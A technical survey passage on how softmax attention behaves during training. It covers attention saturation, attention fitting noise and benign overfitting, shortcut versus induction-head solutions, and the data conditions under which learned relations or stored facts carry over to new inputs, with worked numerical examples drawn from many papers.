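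Given the new input SP, the trained model attends to S and predicts V, which Huang and colleagues consider sensible. By the same rule, the model follows VP with an object, though they suggest that another punctuation mark might be better. Nothing in the training data bears on either case. S and V score higher than P only because training pushed P's score below zero and left theirs unchanged. The theorem predicts how the model behaves on unseen sentences, but whether that behaviour is correct depends on the language.

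### Scan and Snap

Tian and colleagues let the output layer train at the same time as attention. Their analysis makes three main assumptions:

- The model has no information about word order.
- Inputs are so long that each word's frequency matches its probability.
- The output layer learns much faster than attention.

They also assume that each next word always follows the same last word, and that the contexts of different next words overlap only weakly.

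Attention starts uniform. During the "scan" stage, distinct tokens, which occur with only one next word, gain attention because they identify that word. A common token such as "the" loses attention, at least when it is the only common token. The proof needs further conditions if there are several.

Distinct tokens also compete for attention, and those that co-occur least with the query lose their share first. Suppose three distinct tokens make up 40%, 30% and 10% of the contexts for some next word. Their total shares of attention start in the ratio 4 to 3 to 1. When the leading token's score has risen by 1.15, the relative-gain formula gives it 3 times the attention of the second token, up from 1.3, and 12 times that of the third, up from 4.

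Then the changes slow sharply, which is the "snap". Attention learns from prediction errors that pass back through the output layer. This signal first strengthens as the output weights grow. After roughly 2K ln M/η steps, where K is the number of possible next words, M the size of the vocabulary and η the output layer's learning rate, the predictions are nearly right and the signal fades. The signal weakens further because the common token, which made different contexts look alike, has lost most of its attention.

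For K = 10, M = 1,000 and η = 0.5, the slowdown comes after about 280 steps. After that, the growth factor in the relative-gain formula grows no faster than ln t. Training for 1,000,000 steps instead of 1,000 increases it by no more than about 60%. The leading token still gains slightly, but the mixture of tokens looks fixed.

A higher learning rate for the output layer makes the slowdown start earlier and leaves attention spread over more tokens, while a higher rate for the attention layer makes attention sparser. Simulations confirmed both effects when the output layer's rate was more than about twice the attention layer's. In one-layer and three-layer transformers trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, attention in the first layer also became sparse and then stopped changing visibly, although the learning rate stayed constant.

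The calculation behind the slowdown is only an estimate. It covers one common token and treats several changing quantities as constants.

### Why the two answers differ

In the model of Tarzanagh and colleagues, only attention can reduce the loss, so training stops pushing on it only when one token has all the attention. In *Scan and Snap*, the output layer can also reduce the loss by increasing its own weights. With a logistic or cross-entropy loss, the errors then shrink roughly as 1/t. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … over t steps is about ln t, so the total push on attention grows only logarithmically, and the gap grows as the logarithm of that total.

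In theory, even growth this slow has no upper limit. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) proves this for a simplified head in which the scores and value vectors train together with a logistic loss. One token's share of the attention approaches 100%, but the theorem's lower bound on the attention ratio grows only in proportion to ln t. With two tokens, the paper's equations make R grow roughly as (ln t)². The estimate in *Scan and Snap* also implies that the leading distinct token would eventually dominate, though no real training run would last long enough.

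The table compares the settings for a pair of tokens with strict priority. The last column shows how much R increases between 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps, calculated from the leading terms for long training.

| Analysis | What trains | Growth of the score gap | Increase in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudeva and colleagues | Attention, with normalised steps | Proportional to t | Exponential in the number of steps |
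| Tarzanagh and colleagues | Attention | ln t | 1,000 times |
| Li and colleagues | Attention | ln t | 1,000 times |
| Varre and colleagues, two tokens | Values and attention | 2 ln ln t | 4 times |
| Tian and colleagues | Fast output layer, slow attention | At most about ½ ln ln t | At most about 1.3 times |

The loss also affects how the gap grows. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) finds that in a copying task with a squared loss, the attention matrix grows in proportion to ½ ln t. The gap in the teacher models grew at the same rate, and R would increase about 32 times over the same period. On the even pairs task, Huang and colleagues found that attention almost stops changing, but their proof covers only a limited stretch of training, so it doesn't conflict with unbounded growth later.

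For ordinary transformers, joint training is the more realistic assumption, and the output layer often changes first, as it did in Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments. But the optimisers used in practice can make attention grow faster than plain gradient descent would. Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and found that normalised steps reduced the training loss about as fast as Adam and much faster than stochastic gradient descent. *MERIT* (2025) reports that when GPT models train on large batches with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the largest attention scores rise sharply, after which attention collapses onto single tokens and training becomes unstable.

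Designers can also limit the growth. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) rescales the queries and keys to a controlled size before computing the scores. With this change, the largest score rose more and more slowly and then levelled off, though learned scaling factors could still increase it a little. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that such a limit also restricts how selective attention can be. By the share formula, one token among 10,000 must have a score gap of 11.4 to receive 90% of the attention. If the scores can differ by at most 8, no token can receive more than 23%.

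### Saturation on the wrong token

A weight close to 1 shows which token attention came to favor during training, but not whether that token was the right one. In the example with tokens A, B and C, attention can saturate on A even though C has five times as much support.

The winning token can even be arbitrary. In the model of Varre and colleagues, every token has its own trainable value vector, so any token, or an even mixture of them, could produce the right output. All tokens start with equal attention. The token whose value vector happens to point slightly more in the right direction gains attention first, and its value vector then learns faster because a vector's gradient is proportional to its attention weight. Varre and colleagues prove that the tokens' initial order never changes. A different random start would have produced a different winner and an equally sharp attention map.

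In a full transformer the data limit this freedom, but training settings still matter. When Tian and colleagues used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, different learning rates made attention settle on different subsets of the distinct tokens. They also point out that a common token can look distinct in a small dataset if it happens to occur with only one next word. Attention would then grow towards it as it would towards a reliable clue. Under some conditions, attention can even saturate on tokens that contain only noise.

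## When does attention settle on noise, and does that hurt?

Accidents in a finite training set can cause gradient descent to raise the attention scores of irrelevant tokens. Suppose a photograph of a cat carries the label "dog" by mistake. The patch with the cat's face then has negative usefulness, because it pushes the output away from the given label, while some patch of wallpaper may push the output towards that label by chance. By the gradient formula, the wallpaper's score rises, and it keeps rising because the same photograph returns in every pass through the data.

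Training on the population loss avoids this problem. *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (Truong, 2026) proves that, in a simple attention model trained on this loss, the learned query converges to the direction of the informative signal, up to sign. With limited data, the outcome depends on the signal strength, the noise strength and the number of training examples, n (not the number of tokens).

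### How many examples attention needs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*, study a small vision transformer whose training labels are all correct. Each token is a noisy copy of one of several patterns, two of which decide the label by majority vote. An image is positive if it contains more copies of the first pattern than of the second. In a positive image, copies of the first pattern are label-relevant tokens and copies of the second are confusion tokens. In a negative image, these roles are reversed.

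Instead of a single signal-to-noise ratio, the theorem uses three quantities:

- α, the average share of label-relevant tokens
- τ, the largest distance between a token and its pattern
- σ, the error of the starting value matrix, which should map the patterns to perpendicular directions.

Apart from a small term that depends on the step size, the number of examples that suffices for zero test error is of order

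1/(α − c(σ + τ))²

where c is a constant. Token noise and a poor starting model therefore act like a smaller share of label-relevant tokens. If c were 1 and 30% of the tokens were label-relevant, raising σ + τ from 0.1 to 0.2 would quadruple the number of examples.

If the query and key matrices stay frozen, the number of training examples that is sufficient when noise is low grows as 1/α⁴ instead of 1/α², where α is the fraction of tokens that are relevant to the label. When that fraction is 10%, 1/α⁴ is 100 times as large as 1/α². Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that frozen attention needs more data, but in simulations the number of examples needed also grew as 1/α⁴ with frozen matrices and 1/α² with trained ones.

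Training also concentrates attention on the label-relevant tokens, whose total share approaches 1, up to a small amount set by the step size. But some of this preference exists before training, because the theorem assumes a good starting model in which the query and key of each deciding pattern nearly coincide. With no noise and no starting error, a label-relevant token would already give another token of its kind e ≈ 2.7 times as much attention as it gives a token of a different kind.

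### Wrong labels and two gradient steps

*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) studies data in which a randomly chosen share f of the examples has the wrong label. Each example has one signal token and at least one noise token. The signal token is one of two fixed, perpendicular vectors of length ρ, and the true class determines which one. The noise tokens are random Gaussian vectors with d entries and a length of about √d, so the signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ρ/√d.

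The network has one trainable value vector and one trainable query vector, both starting at zero. In the first gradient step, only the value vector changes. It moves towards the tokens of examples labelled positive and away from those of examples labelled negative. About n/2 examples contain the same signal token, while each noise token occurs in only one example. The effects of the examples that share a signal token add up, although each mislabelled example cancels a correctly labelled one.

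From the coefficients that Magen and colleagues give for this step, we can compare two kinds of support. One is the support of the signal token for the true class, and the other is the support of a noise token for the label of its own example. The first divided by the second is

(1 − 2f)/2 × n × SNR²

The SNR is squared because a longer token both moves the value vector further and responds to it more strongly.

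This quotient indicates where attention goes next. In a mislabelled example, the signal token counts against the label, so attention moves to the noise. In a correctly labelled example, the signal and noise tokens both support the label, and attention moves to whichever supports it more.

Suppose tokens have 900 entries, so noise tokens have a length of about 30. The signal token has a length of 3, so the SNR is 0.1. Ten percent of the labels are wrong.

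| Training examples n | n × SNR² | Support of the signal token relative to a noise token | Attention in correctly labelled examples moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 | noise |
| 250 | 2.5 | 1 | neither |
| 400 | 4 | 1.6 | signal |

Quadrupling the data moves attention from the noise to the signal, even though each example is as noisy as before. Magen and colleagues ran simulations with the same d and f, varying the signal strength and the number of examples, and trained each model to 100% training accuracy. The boundary between low and high test accuracy followed n × SNR² = 2.1, which is 210 examples in this case. The estimate of 250 comes from the first step alone, so its close agreement with the simulations is partly luck.

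Above the threshold, the model fits the correctly labelled training examples after one step, but not the mislabelled ones. The mislabelled examples then have the largest errors, so they dominate the second step. Attention moves to their noise tokens, and the value vector gives those tokens more weight. Magen and colleagues prove that after this second step the model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, yet its error on new, correctly labelled examples still approaches zero as n and d grow. This is called benign overfitting. The memorised noise does little harm because a new example's noise tokens are almost perpendicular to the memorised ones, while its signal token is the same as in training.

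The theorem guarantees little separation between signal and noise tokens in correctly labelled examples. With two tokens and the weakest signal it allows, the noise token gets at least 97% of the attention in a mislabelled example. In a correctly labelled example, the signal token is guaranteed only half, the same as under uniform attention. The model can therefore rely mostly on the value vector to recognise the class.

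The conditions are also strict. The step size has to lie within a band 2% wide, because the first step must leave the errors on the two groups of examples in the right proportion. The dimension d has to exceed n²/f² times a constant and a logarithm, where n is the number of examples and f is the fraction with wrong labels. For 200 examples and 5% wrong labels, that is more than 16 million. Simulations suggest that these conditions are stricter than necessary. With 200 examples and d = 40,000, benign overfitting appeared after two steps, and in a similar run with a smaller step size it appeared after about 150.

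### Is the threshold necessary?

Magen and colleagues describe a large enough SNR as necessary and sufficient, but they prove the two claims for different cases. They prove that an SNR of order 1/√n is sufficient for the two gradient steps and for max-margin solutions, which fit all the labels by the widest margin that a given parameter size permits. They prove that it is necessary only for a max-margin solution with two tokens per example. Below the threshold, that solution still fits all the training labels but misclassifies at least 1 in 16 new examples. For gradient descent, the evidence that the threshold is necessary comes from the boundary in the simulations.

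*Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves a second result, for a network that trains full query, key and value matrices by gradient descent from random values. If n × SNR² is above some constant, the test loss approaches zero. If it is below another constant, the training loss still becomes tiny but the test loss stays high. The proof depends on a feedback loop. More attention to the signal makes the value matrix learn the signal faster, which in turn makes attending to the signal more useful. When noise has the initial advantage, the loop strengthens attention to noise instead.

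This data has no wrong labels, so "overfitting" here only means driving the training loss close to zero. Magen and colleagues consider wrong labels essential to the question, because without them a model can fit the training data perfectly by learning only the signal.

In the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, the boundary lay near n × SNR² = 1,000, far above 2.1. Most of the gap comes from how they define SNR. One noise token in each of their examples is 20 times as strong as the others, but their SNR uses the strength of the weaker ones. If SNR is calculated with the strong token instead, the boundary is 1,000/20², or 2.5. Signal-to-noise ratios from different papers can be compared only if they refer to the same noise.

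Their proof also suggests that attention maps may be less selective on new images than on training images. By the end of training, almost all the attention in the training images goes to the signal, including attention from the noise tokens. In a new image, the noise tokens don't systematically attend more to the signal. The model still classifies the image correctly because its value matrix has learned the signal.

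Attention can even stay close to uniform without harm. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies training on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to raise the loss. Small alterations have little effect on training. Moderate ones cancel the difference between the updates for signal and noise, so the attention weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model. It still reaches a low test error, but only under a stricter condition on n × SNR².

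### When only attention can learn the wrong labels

A trainable value vector gives the network an easy way to memorise. Sakamoto and Sato (2025) remove this option in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* by fixing the value vector in advance, aligned with the true classes. They train only the attention, so the network can fit a wrong label only by selecting a different token.

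Each example has a relevant token, which contains the full signal of the example's class. A few other tokens contain a weak class signal, and in one of them, the confusing token, that signal belongs to the wrong class. The remaining tokens are pure noise. The SNR is again the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise, but here the relevant token also contains noise.

Simulations with 20 training examples, 4 of them mislabelled on average, show three outcomes. The values of n × SNR² follow from the published settings.

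| Outcome | n × SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful overfitting | 0.1 | 100% | 87% |
| Benign overfitting | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| No overfitting | 200 | 80% | 100% |

In the last row, the model selects the relevant token in every example, so its predictions contradict the labels on every mislabelled example and no others. This doesn't happen in the theorems of Magen and colleagues, because a trainable value vector can memorise the noise in mislabelled examples however strong the signal is.

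In this theorem, the threshold SNR² = 1/n separates benign overfitting from no overfitting, whereas for Magen and colleagues it separates harmful overfitting from benign. Attention can favour a relevant token because of the signal it shares with other examples or the noise that is unique to it. The effect of the shared signal adds up over the examples. If n × SNR² is much larger than 1, this effect dominates, and the correctly labelled majority determines what attention selects in the mislabelled examples too, so there is no overfitting. If n × SNR² is much smaller than 1, each example's own noise dominates. Attention in a mislabelled example then first moves away from the relevant token and later settles on the confusing one, and the overfitting is benign.

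New examples don't contain the memorised noise, so only the shared part helps with them, and below the threshold that part grows slowly. The training time in the theorem contains the factor exp(1/(n × SNR²)), which is about 150 when n × SNR² is 0.2 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. The network can therefore fit the training data early but do well on new data only much later, a delay researchers call grokking.

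Benign overfitting requires SNR² to be well below 1/n, and the theorem also requires it to be at least of order d^(−1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, both can hold only if n is smaller than the fourth root of d. If tokens have 10,000 entries, for example, there must be fewer than 10 training examples. The simulations used 20 examples and d = 2,000, well outside this range, and still behaved as described. There is no full theorem for harmful overfitting, but Sakamoto and Sato argue that chance overlaps between noise vectors outweigh the signal when SNR² falls far below 1/√d.

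### Following only the sign of the gradient

All these results are for plain gradient descent, where the signal can outgrow the noise because small contributions from many examples add up. Adam can weaken this advantage by rescaling each parameter's step. Adam is hard to analyse directly, so theorists use sign gradient descent as a stand-in. This method moves every parameter by the same fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of its gradient.

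Suppose the signal is a single entry of size 1, and each of 200 examples also has a noise patch with 100 random entries of typical size 1 that don't overlap with the noise in other examples. In the first step of gradient descent, the signal's support grows by 1 unit and a noise patch's support grows by 100/200, or 0.5 units. Sign gradient descent moves each of these entries by the same amount, no matter how many examples share it, so the noise patch's support grows about 80 times as fast as the signal's.

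*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) follows such a run from start to finish. Each example has two patches, one with the signal and one with sparse noise, and all the labels are correct. The step numbers in the table come from one simulation.

| Steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The value matrix learns to use each example's noise patch to predict its label. |
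| 2–10 | The queries and keys of each noise patch align. |
| 10–40 | The noise determines how queries and keys respond to the signal. |
| 40–2,000 | The noise patch stops attending to the signal, and the remaining responses change sign to match. |

The score between two patches is a sum over many neurons of a query response times a key response. At the start of training, a neuron's two responses to a noise patch have the same sign about half the time, in 1,035 of 2,000 cases. By step 10, they have the same sign in 1,967 cases. Nearly all the terms in the noise patch's score with itself are then positive, so the patch increasingly attends to itself.

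In the third stage, the responses to the signal are still tiny, and their signs depend on the majority sign among the noise responses. The key response to the signal takes the opposite sign to most query responses to noise, which lowers the noise patch's score for the signal. The query response to the signal takes the same sign as most key responses to noise, which raises the signal patch's score for the noise. Up to this point, all attention weights have stayed near 50%.

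In the fourth stage, the weight that the noise patch gives to the signal collapses towards zero. The signal patch keeps dividing its attention equally for a while, but eventually it also attends to the noise. The training loss is still high when the signs settle, and it falls exponentially only after that. Attention has therefore saturated on the noise before the model fits the training data.

The theorem states that the test loss stays above a constant. The model may still misclassify only a few new examples, because the loss also penalises correct answers given with little confidence. Li and colleagues say the error rate depends on the size of the starting weights.

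The theorem also does not prove that sign gradient descent is worse than gradient descent. It assumes noise patches at least of order n² times as long as the signal, so n × SNR² is at most of order 1/n³. At that level, the other theorems suggest that gradient descent would also memorise. The evidence for the comparison comes from experiments. Gradient descent trained more slowly on synthetic data, but on noisy images of handwritten digits it had a lower test loss at all the noise levels tried. Adam also did worse than gradient descent on the digits. On the synthetic data, it went through stages similar to those of sign gradient descent, although with common settings one of the late sign changes did not occur. Li and colleagues conclude that people who train with Adam need cleaner data.

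### An exact test error

Most of these theorems apply only when n × SNR² is sufficiently large or sufficiently small. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2026) calculate the exact test error for values in between. In their data, each token has d entries, all containing noise of typical size 1. Positive examples also have a weak signal of length θ added to a few of their L tokens, at random positions, while negative examples contain only noise. The number of examples, n, grows in proportion to d, so n × SNR², which here equals θ² × n/d, stays constant.

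For linear classifiers, the SNR is defined as θ/√L times the number of signal tokens, because averaging over L tokens dilutes the signal. With a fixed number of signal tokens, a linear classifier needs a θ of order √L to classify long inputs perfectly, while attention with ideal weights needs only order ln L. For 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants, that is a θ of 100 for the linear classifier and 9.2 for attention.

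To study whether training finds good weights, Barnfield and colleagues split the data into two batches. On the first batch, one gradient step moves the output weights and the next moves the query away from zero. They then freeze the query and fully fit the output weights on the second batch. Because the batches are independent, the query can't have memorised noise in the examples used to fit the output weights.

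The final error depends on how well the query aligns with the signal. Their cosine similarity approaches 1 as the first batch grows, and the shortfall is proportional to d divided by that batch's size. A system of equations gives the test error, and its predictions matched simulations with L = 10, θ = 5 and d = 1,000, where attention had a lower error than two linear classifiers.

If the first batch is too small or the step sizes are badly chosen, attention to noise can make the model do worse than a linear classifier, even with unlimited data in the second batch and more training of the output layer. A poorly aligned query gives large weights to tokens whose noise happens to match it, whereas a plain average lets the noise in different tokens cancel.

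### Perfect training accuracy

A model that reaches 100% accuracy on training data with 20% wrong labels has learned the wrong labels too. In Sakamoto and Sato's simulations, such models reached either 87% or 100% accuracy on new data, and a model with only 80% training accuracy also reached 100%. When the share of wrong labels is known, a training accuracy equal to the share of correct labels is a better sign than 100%, provided the errors fall on the mislabelled examples.

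Perfect accuracy is more informative when a dataset is too large to memorise. Barnfield and colleagues estimate each model's capacity, the largest number of examples it can typically fit without error. In one setting with two tokens per example, a well-aligned attention model had a higher capacity than a linear classifier that averages the tokens. Both fit the same number of output weights, so the advantage comes from attention selecting the right token. But a linear classifier with separate weights for each position had an even higher capacity, because it had twice as many weights. The formulas for capacity are partly conjectural, though they agreed well with simulations.

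On real data, nobody knows the SNR, so the theory can't predict which kind of overfitting will occur. Sakamoto and Sato took pretrained image and text models, reset the last attention layer and trained only that layer on data with 10% wrong labels. With handwritten digits, the training loss stayed at 0.03 or below, and test accuracy rose from 88.5% with 20 examples to 91.4% with 1,000. With news articles, the training loss was 0.00 at every size, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6% as the number of examples grew. A condition on n × SNR² doesn't explain this fall.

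Relying on individual examples can even be the better strategy. In *Attention over noisy examples* (2026), the training examples serve as keys and values. Making softmax more selective moves attention from mixing classes to averaging the examples of one class, and then to memorising individual examples. Memorising worked well on two standard image datasets, because each class consists of several distinct clusters and the class average matches none of them well.

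Both the theorems and the experiments measure accuracy on correctly labelled examples that the model has not trained on. A model that depends on random accidents in its training data fails this test, because they don't recur in new examples. But it would pass if it relied on a pattern that runs through the whole data source, such as birds nearly always appearing in front of plants, since new examples would share that pattern.

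## What must the training data contain for a learned relation to carry over?

A model may learn to recognise birds by the plants behind them. To detect this, researchers need to test it on out-of-distribution data, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Theorists have proved several conditions under which a learned relation still works on such data. Which condition applies depends on whether the change is in the layout of a sequence, the feature in an image, the wording of a question or its subject.

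### Two rules that fit the same sequences

Kawata and colleagues use their copying task to study changes in layout. When the trigger token appears for the second time, the model must predict the token that followed it the first time. In "tree cup sand KEY moon rope milk door KEY", the trigger is "KEY" and the answer is "moon".

In every training sequence, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. This number is the distance ℓ. It is 3 in the example and can vary from sequence to sequence. Two rules then give perfect accuracy in training:

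- Find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it. Attention that does this is known as an induction head.
- Copy the token in the middle. The second trigger is at position 9, so the answer is at position 5.

The second rule is a shortcut because it fits the training data but fails when an incidental pattern changes. In the test sequence "tree KEY moon cup sand rope milk door KEY", the first rule still gives "moon", but the second gives "sand".

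The network has one attention layer. Each token's vector contains its position, its identity and the identity of the previous token, which an ordinary transformer would need another layer to add. Training consists of one large gradient step on the value matrix and one on the combined query-key matrix. The resulting attention scores contain both rules, and the stronger one determines the prediction.

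### The max-sum ratio

Attention starts uniform, so by the gradient formula each training sequence changes the scores in inverse proportion to its length, 2ℓ + 3. Only sequences with a distance of 3 increase the score between positions 9 and 5. Every sequence with a given trigger increases the score between that trigger and the token after its earlier occurrence, whatever the distance. Varying the distance therefore spreads the positional signal across many scores, so each gets a weaker signal, but doesn't divide the content signal. Adding more triggers divides the content signal instead, because each trigger has its own content score.

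Kawata and colleagues measure diversity by the max-sum ratio of the distances:

max-sum ratio = (largest value of q_ℓ/ℓ) / (sum of q_ℓ/ℓ over all ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the probability of distance ℓ. The strongest positional signal divided by the content signal is roughly this ratio times the number of possible triggers.

If the distance is always 3, the sum has a single term and the ratio is 1. If the distances from 3 to 8 are equally likely, the probabilities cancel, which leaves

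(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.333/1.218 ≈ 0.27

| Distances in training | Max-sum ratio | Positional signal relative to content signal, with 2 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 13 to 18, equally likely | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The paper's heat maps for the first two cases agree with the estimate. The positional part of the query-key matrix is stronger when the distance is always 3, and the content part is stronger when it varies. The last row shows that longer distances also lower the ratio, even when the range is no wider.

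The theorem has two thresholds, both on the order of 1 over the number of triggers. If the max-sum ratio is below the lower threshold, the trained model copies correctly for every layout that fits within its maximum length. If the ratio is above the upper threshold, the model fails on some layouts. The same holds for a finite sample, although the number of sequences the proof requires grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size. In simulations, 8,192 sequences were enough to show the transition.

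### The cost of diversity

Adding long distances to a range that starts at 1 lowers the ratio very slowly, because the shortest distance keeps the largest share of the sum. Suppose there are 10 triggers and the ratio must not exceed 1/10. If all distances in the range are equally likely, a range starting at 1 has to extend to 12,367, while one starting at 10 only has to extend to 26.

The computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues prove that the distribution requiring the least computation per sequence gives each distance a probability proportional to its size, up to the number of triggers. For 10 triggers, distance 10 is then ten times as likely as distance 1, and no distance exceeds 10. The average squared distance is 55, compared with 348 for the range from 10 to 26. The best distribution could be different if the number of sequences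 also counted.

A three-layer transformer with all its parameters trained together by AdamW behaved similarly, though its transition was less sharp. As the range of distances widened, accuracy on new layouts rose and the model copied the middle token less often. The theory covers only models that number positions from the start of the text. Many language models use relative positions instead, which may permit other shortcuts.

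### Diversity and the length of training

The theorem covers only two gradient steps, so it can't show whether the content rule would survive longer training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines this question experimentally in a related task. Each sequence comes from one of K sources, and each source has its own table of probabilities for which of ten symbols comes next, given the current one.

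A two-layer transformer can memorise all K tables and work out which one produced the sequence. Or it can look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which also works for a source it has never met. The outcome depends on K:

- Below a first threshold, the model memorises the tables and never learns the general rule.
- Between the first and a second threshold, it learns the general rule but later goes back on it and memorises.
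- Above the second threshold, it keeps the general rule for as long as training continues.

In the middle range, the training loss keeps falling while performance on new sources gets worse. Memorised tables predict the training sequences better than the general rule of counting from a short context, so gradient descent moves the model from the rule to the tables. Halving the remaining distance between K and the second threshold makes the general rule last about four times as long.

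Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between the two solutions. The second seems to come from a limit on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. A dataset diverse enough for a short training run may therefore not be diverse enough for a long one.

### A new feature in familiar groups

A learned layout can help when the content changes but the layout stays the same. Jelassi and colleagues take the vision transformer that has learned the hidden groups of patches and apply it to images with the same groups but a different feature. They keep the attention scores fixed and retrain only the value vector.

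Retraining with the attention fixed requires at most a power of ln D labelled images, where D is the number of patches. Any algorithm that does not know the groups needs at least a power of D. The theorems do not give the exponents, but if they were 2 for ln D and ½ for D, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 patches would multiply the first bound by 4 and the second by about 32. Retraining needs fewer images because the fixed attention already adds up the patches that belong together, leaving only one new direction to find.

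This count excludes the images from which the model first learned the groups. If the groups change, the old attention would combine unrelated patches, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Jelassi and colleagues conclude that efficient transfer requires patch association, in which each patch attends most to its own group. But the alternative solution, in which each group attends to a partner group, would probably transfer just as well, so it may be enough for attention to reflect the groups in some other form.

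### Facts that fine-tuning never revisits

A language model may be trained on a fact many times and still fail to give it as the answer to a question. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) analyses when fine-tuning on some questions lets a model answer questions about other facts it has stored. The paper's model has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, a small network that processes the attention output.

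Each pre-training sentence contains some irrelevant context, a subject, a relation phrase and an answer, as in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". P phrases share the same meaning, such as "was born in", "comes from" and "hails from". Frequent facts appear with K of these phrases, chosen at random, and rare facts with only one. In a question, a format token replaces the phrase. Fine-tuning uses n of the frequent facts, and the test uses all the others.

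After two steps of pre-training, the context's attention weight falls to at most 1/d, where d is the dimension of the token vectors, while the subject and the phrase get weights similar to each other. If d is 1,000, the subject and the phrase each receive at least 333 times as much attention as the context. The ratio must be large because the norm of the context's vector is about √d times theirs.

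Whether the model can answer questions then depends on the feed-forward layer. In pre-training, the model learned to continue a subject with a phrase, so at first it tends to answer a question about Marie Curie with "was born in". In the proof, the gradient from each fine-tuning example makes the format token suppress the phrases the model associates with that example's subject. Other subjects share those phrases, so once the format token suppresses all P of them, the stored answer can become the most likely output even for subjects that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

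### How much fine-tuning is enough?

Fine-tuning therefore has to cover the phrases, not the facts. If n is at least a constant times P, Xu and Chen prove that the error on the remaining facts is at most

P × exp(−nK²/(2P²))

The exponential is a standard bound on the probability that a given phrase occurs with fewer than half as many fine-tuning facts as expected. Multiplying by P accounts for all the phrases. Leaving aside the unspecified constants, the formula gives these requirements:

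| Phrases in total, P | Phrases per fact, K | Fine-tuning facts needed for an error bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 243 |
| 20 | 10 | 61 |
| 40 | 5 | 1,062 |

The formula does not include the number of stored facts, so in this model 243 questions could be enough to make either a thousand or a million facts accessible. Writing each fact in more ways during pre-training helps a great deal, but a larger pool of phrases is harder to cover.

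If nK/P is below some constant, the error after fine-tuning stays above a fixed level, no matter how well the model has stored the facts. With 20 phrases and 5 per fact, this happens when n is below about 4 times that constant. The theorem doesn't cover the range between this point and the numbers in the table.

Low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts the update to a simple form to save memory, also works, but the bound on n then grows with P² and with the width of the feed-forward layer. Fine-tuning for too long can do harm, because the format token starts to make the answers that occurred in fine-tuning more likely, whatever the subject.

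Xu and Chen tested the predictions by training GPT-2 from scratch on facts about films and their directors. Accuracy on facts outside the fine-tuning set rose with the number of phrasings in pre-training and with the number of fine-tuning questions. They also fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B on questions about capitals. It answered 26.4% of the test questions exactly after fine-tuning on popular places and 20.9% after fine-tuning on obscure ones. This fits the theory if popular places appear in more phrasings, but Xu and Chen measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and did not count phrasings. Popular facts may also be easier to use for other reasons.

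### Similarity before attributes

The order of the training data can matter as much as its content. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, study whether a model extends an attribute from one thing to a similar one. A training set might contain three facts:

1. A chair is used for resting.
2. A sofa is used for resting.
3. A sofa is furniture.

The test is whether the model infers that a chair is furniture. The planted data contain N such sets, each with its own pair of things, their shared use, and their category.

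In the theory, the attention layer, including its value matrix, trains before the final layer. If the model starts with facts 1 and 2, "chair" and "sofa" must both produce "resting", so their value vectors move in the same direction and their cosine similarity approaches 1. When the final layer later learns to connect the sofa's vector with "furniture", the chair's vector produces "furniture" too, and the test error is zero.

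If the model instead starts with facts 1 and 3, the chair's vector has to produce "resting" and the sofa's "furniture", and the two vectors remain nearly at right angles. The final layer can still learn fact 2 afterwards, so the model fits all three facts, but its error on the test is 1 − 1/N, the same as guessing among the N categories. A model trained on all three facts together does succeed on the test, although the proof requires the facts about use to occur more often than the fact about category.

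The theorem assumes that the value matrix is frozen after the first phase, so the vectors cannot align later. This assumption makes the wrong order look especially bad, but the effect was almost as strong in experiments with GPT-2, where all the parameters kept training. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned three pretrained models on facts in ordinary language. The table shows how often each model drew the expected conclusion.

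| Model | All facts together | Category last | Shared use last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, synthetic data | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The pretrained models probably knew some of the categories already, which could explain why the unfavourable order did less damage. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker in the largest model, whose full internal vectors hardly differed between the training orders. A clearer difference appeared only when the researchers kept only the strongest 20% of activations at certain tokens.

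### Chains of two facts

The same theory covers questions that combine two facts. Suppose a model learns who directed each film and where each director was born, and is then asked where a particular film's director was born. The model uses separate parameters to produce a name as an answer and to read it as an input, and nothing in the two sets of facts connects those parameters.

Xu and colleagues prove that the model can't combine the facts unless the training data also include "identity bridges", examples in which the input and the answer are the same director's name. The film and its director then get similar value vectors, just as the chair and the sofa did. In GPT-2, adding these examples raised accuracy on the combined questions from 0% to 99.7%.

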